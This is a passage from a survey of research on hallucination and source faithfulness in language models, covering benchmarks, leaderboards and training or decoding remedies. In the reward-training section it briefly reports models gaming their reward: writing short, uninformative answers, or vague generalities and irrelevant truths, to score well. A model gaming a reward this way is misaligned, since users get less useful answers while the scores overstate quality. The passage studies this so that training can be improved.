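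Of the 876 test items, 446 used a concise prompt and 430 an ordinary one. The paper doesn't make clear whether both groups contained the same questions. If the concise group had harder questions, the models would have done worse on it regardless of the prompt. A large imbalance is unlikely, however, because several models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Max, performed about equally well on both groups.

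The finding is consistent with the arithmetic if brevity can change which claim comes first. The six-claim illustration assumes that a short answer keeps the most reliable claim and drops the rest. When a question has a false premise, the most reliable claim is that the premise is false, but a model asked for a few words may omit that correction and just give a name, which leaves the error in place.

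No direct replication appears to have been published. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, December 2025) reported that newer models, including reasoning models, were no better at resisting false premises, but it did not report a new comparison of concise and ordinary prompts. The original study left out reasoning models, so their response to instructions to be concise remains unclear.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found the opposite effect on standard test problems. He tested prompts that asked for brief answers on 115 problems, 7.7% of the original set, on which large models had done worse than small ones. For mathematics, the prompts limited responses to fewer than 50 words. The large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points from 40.2%, while the small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

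Hakim attributes the gain to brief prompts keeping large models from writing long answers that lead them into mistakes. But he had selected problems that the large models often got wrong, so almost any change of prompt could have improved their scores, and the result doesn't show what would happen on the other 92.3% of problems. The gain also varied by subject. On BoolQ, whose yes-or-no questions come with a passage, brief prompts left the gap between small and large models almost unchanged, at 24.3 points compared with 23.5. Hakim suggests that the models need answers of some length to connect information from different sentences of the passage.

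## Observations of current models and products

Tests of finished models and products show how often errors occur, but they rarely show why, because training, retrieval and prompting all vary at once. The results also become outdated quickly, as most of the detailed ones come from 2024 and 2025 and developers have since replaced many of the models tested.

### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

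Vectara, a company that sells RAG products, has ranked models by hallucination rate since 2023. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao et al., 2025) describes how the original ranking worked. Vectara asked each model to summarize short articles (median length 217 words) concisely, using only the text of each article. Vectara then used its own detector, HHEM, to check whether each summary was faithful.

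According to Vectara, the current version of its leaderboard uses a commercial edition of HHEM to score each summary from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count against a model, but the leaderboard lists each model's answer rate and average summary length.

Ecosyste.ms, a website that indexes software projects, keeps a copy of the older table from August 2025. Its first six rows were:

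| Model | Hallucination rate | Answer rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finix-S1-32B | 0.6% | 99.8% | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 100.0% | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 0.8% | 99.7% | 61.5 |
| o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 100.0% | 79.5 |
| Mockingbird-2-Echo | 0.9% | 100.0% | 74.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.1% | 89.5% | 73.2 |

The model with the longest summaries had the lowest rate, so these rows show no penalty for length, although the differences are tiny. Kimi K2 failed to summarise about a tenth of the articles. If those were the harder ones, its rate of 1.1% is too favourable. Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results, since it makes Mockingbird-2-Echo and scored the models with its own detector.

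Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, report that such detectors are weak. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. The open version of HHEM scored 64.4% on RAGTruth's summaries when it judged each summary as a whole. The commercial version may do better.

### Judging with annotated examples

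FaithJudge, the researchers' alternative, shows a language model the mistakes that people found in other answers based on the same source. It builds on FaithBench, a set of 75 articles, each with summaries by ten models. Annotators marked the unfaithful spans and labelled them "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable". Benign spans contain information missing from the article but supported by general knowledge, like Ottawa's population in the earlier example.

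To judge a new summary, the model receives the article, the other summaries and the annotators' marks. Different models presumably make similar mistakes on the same article, so the examples help the judge find errors in the new summary.

Tamber and colleagues gave a judge model nine annotated summaries of an article and asked it whether the tenth was faithful. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without examples. The judge missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted content and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 faithful ones.

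Those figures leave out the benign and questionable cases, which were harder. The judge classified 50 of the 84 benign summaries as faithful. Overall, it flagged 421 of the 750 summaries, while annotators gave 547 one of the three labels. FaithJudge therefore probably understates how often models add material, especially true material.

The researchers also applied the method to RAGTruth's three tasks. The percentages for the separate tasks below follow from their counts.

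| Model | Answers to questions | FaithBench summaries | All four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 0.7% | 25.0% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 29.2% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 5.0% | 37.5% | 11.9% |
| o3-mini-high | 6.5% | 34.7% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 40.3% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.4% | 38.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3% | 44.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 44.4% | 28.4% |

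The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) adds later models, with overall rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.8% for DeepSeek's R1 and 15.3% for Grok 3. Neither source lists answer lengths, so these results can't show whether the models with higher rates were more verbose.

Gemini 2.0 Flash has a hallucination rate of 0.7% on Vectara's older leaderboard and 10.2% here, but the two rates come from different detectors and different source texts. FaithBench uses articles on which automatic detectors had disagreed, and Tamber and colleagues kept only the RAGTruth sources on which at least one earlier model had hallucinated. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the model is unfaithful in everyday use.

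The number of responses labeled unfaithful also depends on the judge. Across the four sets, o3-mini labeled 52 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses unfaithful, Gemini 2.0 Flash itself labeled 31, and Llama 4 Maverick labeled 71. The ranking varied less than the rates, since all three judges placed Llama 4 Maverick last among the three models.

### FACTS: grounding in a document

Google's FACTS benchmarks test faithfulness and factual knowledge separately. In the grounding test, each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document.

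An answer that says almost nothing can easily be faithful, so the test also requires answers to address the request. If a user asks why revenue fell, for example, "The company faced challenges in Q3" fails even though the document supports it. Google DeepMind (2024) released the original version with 1,719 examples and used a quality judge to disqualify inadequate answers before a grounding judge checked the rest. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that checks grounding first and then marks inadequate answers as inaccurate. The order doesn't affect the score, because an answer has to pass both checks.

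A single ungrounded claim also makes the whole answer fail, so the test penalizes long answers much more than a claim-level average does. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of being grounded, an answer with 10 claims would pass 82% of the time and one with 30 claims only 55% of the time, although both would average 98% on Ragas faithfulness.

Cheng and colleagues compared the benchmark's two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with human ratings of 320 responses. Their accuracy figures imply that people accepted 252 responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 245, and GPT-5 accepted 205. People had accepted 69 of the 115 responses that GPT-5 rejected. The benchmark averages the two judges' scores, so it may understate grounding by several points.

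### Models that rank high on one test and low on the other

FACTS Parametric consists of short factual questions that models must answer without a source, such as what the boiling point of triphosgene is. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, which the models probably saw in training. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all answered incorrectly, so the scores are much lower than they would be on ordinary questions.

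The table shows 10 of the 15 models tested, with each model's rank among the 15 in brackets.

| Model | Grounding | Knowledge without a source | Declined to answer without a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% (1) | 63.2% (2) | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% (2) | 30.7% (9) | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% (3) | 55.8% (5) | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% (4) | 76.4% (1) | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% (5) | 30.6% (10) | 14.0% |
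| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% (7) | 16.0% (14) | 67.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% (10) | 58.6% (3) | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% (12) | 51.5% (6) | 3.8% |
| o3 | 36.2% (14) | 57.1% (4) | 1.9% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% (15) | 20.5% (12) | 10.5% |

The rank correlation between the two tests across all 15 models is only about 0.28. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 show the clearest contrast. Flash stayed close to the documents but recalled few of the obscure facts, while o3 recalled many but often failed the grounding test.

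GPT-5 mini and Flash had similarly low scores, but for different reasons. GPT-5 mini declined to answer about two-thirds of the questions, so at most about 16% of its responses were wrong, compared with about 64% for Flash. Someone worried about false statements would therefore prefer GPT-5 mini on this test, despite its lower accuracy.

A low score without a source also matters less if the model can look things up. On a separate set of questions where the models had a search tool, GPT-5 mini scored 67.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.2%.

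These comparisons show a gap between two abilities measured on different answers, so a model could rank high on grounding and low on knowledge without ever adding a false claim to a grounded answer. Google's models may also have an advantage on the knowledge test, because Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the reference answers and graded the responses. However, people verified the reference answers, and a panel of graders from three companies produced the same ranking.

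The two tests also had different leaders in March 2026. GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the knowledge test with 78.9%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter.

The FACTS suite also includes questions about images, where more complete answers can come with more errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8%. GPT-5 covered the essential facts less often (59.9%) but avoided contradictions more often (64.7%). However, Grok 4 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures.

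### Whether reasoning models are less faithful

The FACTS results are mixed for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Both o3 and o4-mini scored well below GPT-4.1, which does not reason this way, as would be expected if reasoning led models to add more of their own material. But GPT-5 with reasoning scored 24 points above GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, ranked first.

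FaithJudge doesn't show a general disadvantage for reasoning models either. R1 and the two Gemini 2.5 models had lower hallucination rates than GPT-4.1's 11.9%, and o3-mini's rate was only slightly higher. These models differ in much more than reasoning, so a fair test would compare the same model with reasoning on and off, and record the length of its answers.

### Legal research tools

Errors in commercial legal research tools can end up in advice to clients or in court filings. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three such tools in the first half of 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three retrieve legal documents before answering. The researchers wrote just over 200 queries and judged the answers by hand.

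They distinguished incorrect answers, which contain false information, from misgrounded ones, which make a true statement but cite a source that doesn't support it. For example, an answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They counted both as hallucinations, and classed refusals and answers that don't cite sources for their claims as incomplete.

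| Tool | Hallucinated | Accurate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% | 65% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% | 42% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% | about 20% | 175 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, a general chatbot of the time, which did so on 43% of the queries. They still made errors, although some of the marketing had suggested they would not.

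Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers and hallucinated most often, and Magesh and colleagues suggest length as one possible reason. Ask Practical Law AI wrote the shortest answers and had a low hallucination rate, but mainly because more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. If we count only accurate and hallucinated answers, about 46% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw's tool and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

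The tools also searched different collections of documents, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. The figures are for the 2024 versions, and both companies have had more than two years to change their tools.

### Explanations checked against a textbook

Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026), in *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, measured how much of a model's explanation a textbook supports. They asked six models 90 popular programming questions from Stack Overflow, supplying up to ten passages from a textbook on Java, Python or Pharo, a less common language. The prompt asked for a detailed but concise explanation, with a page reference for every statement and examples where needed.

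A program extracted subject-predicate-object clauses from each explanation and scored their similarity to clauses from the whole textbook. A clause counted as supported if its similarity to a textbook clause was above 0.7. The researchers chose this threshold to accept paraphrases but reject clauses that only mention the same subject.

| Model | Median share of clauses supported |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.0% |
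| Llama 3 8B | 33.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 33.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 29.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o | 22.2% |

Although the study is from 2026, all six models are from 2024 or earlier. The explanations were typically 212 to 295 words long, but for most models the median number of supported clauses per explanation was only two or three.

These percentages probably understate faithfulness. A clause that correctly combines several textbook sentences may not closely resemble any one of them. Clauses can also be worded similarly but differ in meaning, so some matches may be wrong. The prompt encouraged additions by asking for examples, which the models often supplied from parametric knowledge. For instance, GPT-4o recommended a text converter called UTF8TextConverter, which the Pharo textbook never mentions.

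An explanation with low support could still be correct. Without the passages, the models' median support was 0%, yet they generally answered these popular questions correctly. In a user study, 75 participants rated GPT-4o's explanations after seeing an approved answer. Retrieval raised the median correctness rating by only 0.25 points on a 0–10 scale.

In one case, relying on parametric knowledge prevented an error. One question was about the difference between "self" and "yourself" in Smalltalk, the language on which Pharo is based. The retriever missed the textbook's few references to "yourself", and some of the smaller models wrongly answered that it didn't exist. The larger models usually avoided this mistake by using what they had learned in training.

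## Trials of ways to reduce unsupported content

A model can raise its precision by saying less, so a fair trial of a method for reducing unsupported content also has to report how many true claims the answers still contain, or at least how long and useful the answers are.

RESET, FLAME and the indicator token, discussed earlier with the training experiments, change how developers train a model. Several newer remedies also change training, while others change how a trained model selects words or restrict it to quoting its source.

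### A reward only for answers without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used reinforcement learning to make two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, state fewer falsehoods. The models had no source text, so the experiment concerns factual correctness and not faithfulness. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward works as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers collect real requests to chatbots that call for checkable facts. They search the web for each one, using the response stored with it, and save up to ten pages. They drop requests with fewer than three pages.
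2. During training, the model writes several answers to each request.
3. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant chunks of the saved pages.
4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the request, the whole answer and the chunks, and looks for contradictions. The answer earns 0 if there is any contradiction and 1 if there is none.
5. Training makes an answer more likely if it earned more than the average for that request, and less likely if it earned less.

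If two of eight answers are free of contradictions, the average reward is 0.25. The two clean answers score 0.75 above the average, and the other six score 0.25 below it. If all eight contain contradictions, they all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that request.

The alternative of rewarding the share of claims that the evidence supports, using a scorer such as VeriScore, would let a model raise its reward without correcting errors. An answer with nine true claims and one false one scores 0.9, and adding ten obvious truths raises that to 0.95. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the answer gets no reward until the false claim is corrected or removed.

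Neither reward prevents a model from writing too little, because a single safe claim gets the maximum score under both. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues rely on the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In one experiment with a weak penalty, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty stopped this from happening.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. PopQA has short questions, many about obscure subjects, and GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions. The models could answer "I don't know" on both.

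| Measure | Before training | Reward for share of true claims | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| False claims in other descriptions | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Wrong answers, PopQA | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers, GPQA | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

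The all-or-nothing reward and the reward based on the share of true claims did about equally well on the descriptions, but the all-or-nothing reward did clearly better on short questions and on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on the share of true claims had learned to write vague generalities and irrelevant truths, which would justify a lower AlpacaEval score.

Rewarding overall quality, as rated by a language model, raised the share of false claims in biographies from 76.2% to 80.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

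### Fewer claims, but almost as many true ones

With the all-or-nothing reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while true claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims therefore fell from 21.2 to 5.0. By these totals, 37% of the remaining claims were false. The table's figure of 45.8% is higher, probably because it averages each biography's rate, so short biographies count as much as long ones.

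The model's answers contained fewer claims, but nearly all the claims it dropped were false. Results on the short questions were similar. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's error rates and its accuracy on attempted questions.

| Question set | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after training | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
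| GPQA, after training | 44% | 28% | 28% |

On PopQA, the model's share of right answers fell by about 2 percentage points, while its share of wrong answers fell by 44. The trade-off was less favourable on GPQA, where right answers fell by about 5 points and wrong answers by 22. When the researchers told the model to guess, its accuracy on both sets was within a point of what it had been before training. The training had therefore added or removed little knowledge, but had made the model better at identifying when it was likely to be wrong.

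The model kept its general skills too. Its AlpacaEval responses became shorter, but its win rate without length adjustment stayed at about 59%. Qwen3-4B also kept its general scores, and the share of false claims in its biographies fell from 81.9% to 46.5%.

The reward penalises only contradictions, not invented details that no saved page mentions, so training could in principle favour details too obscure to refute. The final tests reduce this concern because they counted a claim as true only if retrieved text supported it.

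### Rewarding coverage as well as accuracy

With the all-or-nothing reward, answers contained about as many true claims as before. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tried to increase that number. In their method, KLCF, the base model first answers each training question eight times. A program splits the answers into claims and checks them against Wikipedia, and the supported claims form a checklist of facts the model can state. The researchers also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

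During reinforcement learning, each answer earns three rewards for its facts:

- recall = checklist facts stated correctly ÷ all checklist facts
- precision = checklist facts stated correctly ÷ checklist facts stated correctly or contradicted
- truthfulness = the average estimated truth of all the answer's claims

If an answer gets six of ten checklist facts right, contradicts one and omits three, its recall is 0.6 and its precision is 6/7, or 0.86. The truthfulness reward covers claims that aren't on the checklist. A separate penalty discourages excessive length.

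Li and colleagues tested several weightings on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows results on LongWiki, a set of questions that call for long answers. "Recall at 32" is the recall part of F1@K with K set to 32, so it reaches 1 when an answer contains 32 supported claims.

| Reward for facts | Recall at 32 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| Checklist recall and precision only | 0.678 | 0.424 |
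| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 |
| All three (KLCF) | 0.681 | 0.552 |

The truthfulness reward alone gave by far the highest precision, but the answers contained only about 12 supported claims on average, versus 21 for the base model. Adding the checklist rewards restored the lost coverage and kept part of the gain in precision. Using FActScore as the reward instead, which also measures only precision, lowered recall to 0.532 and raised precision only to 0.473.

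KLCF was also effective on the instruction-tuned version of the model. On LongFact, another set of questions for long answers, recall at 64 rose from 0.412 to 0.686 and precision from 0.788 to 0.808. If we ignore the cap at 64 claims, the average answer went from about 26 true claims to 44, and from about 7 false claims to 10. The answers became slightly more accurate per claim, but the main change was that they contained more claims. This would probably suit a reader who wants a thorough overview, but it might not suit one for whom any additional false claim is a serious problem.

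A language model judge preferred the KLCF answers 97.6% of the time in this test. This figure calls for some caution because such judges often favour longer answers. Some of the paper's F1 scores also look wrong. For example, the instruction-tuned model has an F1 of 0.578 on LongWiki with precision and recall both at 0.548, but F1 can't exceed the average of the two.

### Correcting preference pairs

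A model can learn to make false claims from preference data when annotators choose the more impressive answer over the more accurate one. For example, annotators may prefer a confident sentence that calls Sydney the capital of Australia to the bare answer "Canberra" (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*).

Their method, F-DPO, changes ordinary DPO in two ways. GPT-4o-mini first labels every response in the preference data as factual or not. If the preferred response isn't factual and the rejected one is, the researchers swap them. They then make training push harder on pairs with one factual and one non-factual response. The loss for each pair is:

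- loss = −log σ(β × (*m* − λ × *d*))

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, β is a constant, and *m* measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response. The value of *d* is 1 if only the preferred response is factual and 0 if both responses have the same label. The researchers set λ to 100.

In ordinary DPO, the training signal weakens as *m* grows. With β at 0.1, for example, the signal falls to 12% of its maximum when *m* reaches 20. Subtracting 100 from *m* keeps the signal close to 100%, so the model continues to learn from that pair.

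Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven instruction-tuned models on 45,000 pairs, some of which contained errors deliberately inserted using a language model. GPT-4o-mini then rated the models' answers for factuality from 0 to 10. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored below 5.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
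| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse, which supports the idea that preference data can reward false content. F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on every model, although Gemma 2 2B still ended up worse than before training. Swapping the pairs and strengthening the signal each helped. For Qwen2.5-14B, either change alone cut the rate to between 3% and 4%, and both together cut it to below 1%.

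The gains mostly disappeared on AlpacaEval, whose prompts come from outside the training data. Qwen2.5-14B's rate fell from 0.9% to 0.8%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. The low starting rates left little room for improvement, but the models may also have learned GPT-4o-mini's preferences, since it both labelled the training data and rated the answers.

Its ratings also measure things other than factual accuracy. Under the labelling prompt, vague or incomplete answers count as non-factual. In one test example, GPT-4o-mini cited law and ethics as reasons for giving a factuality score of 1 to a response that encouraged breaking into encrypted systems and a 9 to one that refused.

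TruthfulQA provides better evidence because its multiple-choice score doesn't depend on a judge. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO. F-DPO therefore seems to have made the model better at recognising common misconceptions.

Chaduvula and colleagues don't report answer lengths or count true claims, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from saying less. Helpfulness ratings rose for all seven models on the main test set, so widespread evasion is unlikely, but Qwen3-8B's helpfulness on AlpacaEval fell from 8.21 to 8.00.

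### Training against unfaithful spans

A preference pair penalises a whole response even if only a few words in it are wrong. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, tried to penalise only those words. Four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters wrote about 112,000 summaries of news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked the spans that didn't fit the source. The researchers trained the models to imitate the summaries without marked spans and compared three ways of learning from the rest:

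- Gradient ascent reverses the usual training on the marked words, so the model learns to make them less likely.
- Unlikelihood training has the same aim but uses the loss −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to a marked word.
- Task vector negation trains a separate copy of the model on the unfaithful summaries, then subtracts part of the resulting change in its weights from the main model.

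Gradient ascent worked only when the researchers gave it very little weight. With more weight, it could destroy a model's ability to write coherent text. The formulas suggest that this happens because reversing the usual loss gives log *p*, where *p* is a word's probability. Log *p* falls without limit as *p* approaches zero, so training can always lower the loss by making an already improbable word even less probable. The unlikelihood loss is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.01 when *p* is 0.01, so reducing *p* further barely lowers it.

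The table shows consistency ratings by GPT-4o, on a scale up to 5, for Llama 3.1 8B. The baseline is the same model trained only on faithful summaries.

| Source texts | Baseline | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 4.73 | 4.74 | 4.80 | 4.79 |
| Chat conversations | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |
| BBC articles | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.69 |

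These gains are small, but the baseline was already high. AlignScore also rose for all three methods, which is reassuring because GPT-4o had both marked the training data and rated the results.

An example from Huang and colleagues, who didn't measure length or coverage, shows how a summary can become more faithful by leaving something out. In a conversation, Pam is too busy shopping, cooking and cleaning to collect balloons for a birthday, and Robert offers to go if she texts him the shop's address. The baseline summary explains why Pam is busy but wrongly has Robert providing the address. The summary from unlikelihood training avoids this error, but it is eight words shorter and doesn't explain why she needs help.

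### Letting the user set the level of accuracy

Readers differ in how much detail they think is worth an occasional error, so Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, tried to let users set the balance themselves. Asking for concise answers gives users crude control, but it limits length rather than the share of errors. Gong and colleagues instead asked Mistral 7B for biographies containing only information that met a chosen confidence level, such as 90%, by the model's own estimate.

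When this prompt failed, the researchers trained the model to follow it. They had the model write ordinary biographies of 500 people, then used GPT-4 to split the biographies into facts. The model rated its confidence in each fact, and the researchers removed the least certain facts one by one until the remaining text met the target, as measured by FActScore. GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a paragraph, and the researchers trained the model on these edited biographies, each paired with its target. The table shows how often biographies of 183 other people met each target.

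| Method | 80% target | 90% target | 100% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Target in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Target in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

The difference between 5.5% and 3.8% is only three biographies, so the prompt probably had no effect rather than a harmful one. The model is small and fairly old, and newer ones may follow such a prompt better.

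Training helped, but about seven in eight biographies still missed the 90% target. The last column also suggests that changing the requested percentage doesn't reliably control accuracy. Every completely correct biography also meets the 90% target, so a user who wanted 90% would have done better to ask for 100%.

This improvement comes with a loss of information, because the training examples differ from ordinary biographies mainly in what they leave out. Suppose a biography contains ten claims, ranked by the model's confidence, and the fourth, eighth, ninth and tenth are false.

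| Target | Facts kept | True facts kept | True facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 80% | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 90% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The 80% target removes three errors without removing any true facts. The 90% target also requires removing the error ranked fourth in confidence, which means first removing three true facts to which the model gave lower confidence. The amount of information lost therefore depends on how well the model's confidence matches the truth.

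Gong and colleagues plot the number of facts against accuracy and find that the trained model gave slightly more facts than the prompted one at the same accuracy. But their count includes false facts, so the plot doesn't show how many true facts the trained model lost.

### Comparing predictions with and without the source

Some methods leave the model's weights alone and change how it picks each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice at every step, once with the source in the prompt and once without it. It then favours the words that the source has made more likely:

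- new probability ∝ *p* × (*p* ÷ *q*)^α

Here *p* is the word's probability with the source, *q* is its probability without the source, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With α at 0, the model behaves as usual.

Suppose a company has moved its head office from Toronto to Montreal and the source reports the move, but the model learned the old location in training. With α at 1, each word's weight is *p*² ÷ *q*, and dividing each weight by their total, 2.8, gives the new probabilities.

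| Next word | With the source (*p*) | Without it (*q*) | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.89 |
| Toronto | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Another city | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The same calculation can discourage additions. For example, a model that has just written "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" could either stop or go on to give the population. If the two options are equally likely without the source, a source that doesn't mention population might change the probabilities to 0.7 for stopping and 0.3 for continuing. The adjustment would then raise the probability of stopping to 0.84.

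Shi and colleagues report that the method made summaries more faithful for several families of models, with a gain of 14.3% on factuality metrics for LLaMA. It was especially effective when the source contradicted what a model had learned. The main risk is that the source may be wrong. If the learned answer, Toronto, were correct and the source mistaken, the adjustment would make the model more likely to repeat the error. The method can also roughly double the computation, because the model makes two predictions for every word.

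Researchers were still refining the approach in 2026, for example in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026).

### Checking words during generation

Verifier-guided rewriting repairs an answer after the model has finished it. Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, describe a method that tries to catch errors earlier, in three stages:

1. For each candidate word, the method compares the model's internal representation of the word with the average for the text so far. This similarity makes up 60% of the word's score and its probability makes up 40%. It rejects words that score below 0.4.
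2. It groups accepted words into segments and scores each one on its words, the smoothness of the transitions between them, and its similarity to the prompt. It keeps segments that score at least 0.75, rewrites those between 0.55 and 0.75, and discards the rest.
3. It assembles the segments into an answer and checks the whole for consistency. If the answer fails repeatedly, it returns "cannot answer".

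Similarity is weak evidence that a word is supported. A word with a similarity of 0.8 and a probability of only 0.05 scores 0.50 and passes the first check. Ottawa's real population and an invented figure would probably have similar representations, so they could easily get similar scores.

Token-Guard raised Llama 3.1 8B's average token F1 on seven question sets from 28.3 to 51.0, on a scale of 0 to 100. The best of four alternative methods reached 34.7. For Qwen3-8B, Token-Guard raised the average from 44.3 to 54.0.

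Token F1 doesn't measure how many unsupported claims Token-Guard removed, but in at least one case the method avoided a misreading of the source. When asked how many yards a football player named Gore scored in the first half, two of the other methods gave his total of 148 rushing yards, while Token-Guard correctly identified his 61-yard scoring run.

Part of the gain also comes from Token-Guard's prompt, which instructs the model to rely on the input and answer in a fixed format. On the two question sets that Zhu and colleagues examined in detail, removing this prompt lowered F1 from 56.2 to 43.9. Removing the check on individual words lowered it further, to 37.3, so that check also seems to help. The method was rated slightly less concise than the alternatives, which suggests that the gains didn't come simply from shorter answers.

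### Answering only with quotations

The strictest way to keep a model from adding content is to have it select text from sources instead of writing the answer. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for more than 114,000 research papers on language processing. A retriever finds relevant passages, a small model marks the words that answer the query, and the user sees only those words, copied exactly.

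Every word in the answer therefore comes from a retrieved document, so K-Precision is 1 by design. The paper's title calls this "hallucination-free question answering", which is accurate only if hallucination means invented wording. The answer could still be wrong or misleading, because the system could quote a mistaken paper or a sentence that the quoted paper goes on to reject.

The system's usefulness depends on how well it chooses quotations. Recski and colleagues marked the relevant words in 100 query-passage pairs, then tested the system on them. Precision below is the share of quoted words that they had marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the system quoted.

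| Model choosing the quotations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ACL-Verbatim's own model, 150 million parameters | 65.4% | 45.4% |
| GLM-5 | 44.5% | 53.8% |
| Mistral Small, prompted for whole paragraphs | 34.2% | 73.0% |

ACL-Verbatim's model had the best balance of precision and recall, but it missed more than half of the relevant words, and about a third of what it quoted was not relevant. It often avoided errors by quoting nothing, as it did for 60 passages, when 53 were irrelevant. Mistral Small quoted nothing from only 35 passages, so it found more of the relevant text but also returned much more that didn't answer the query.

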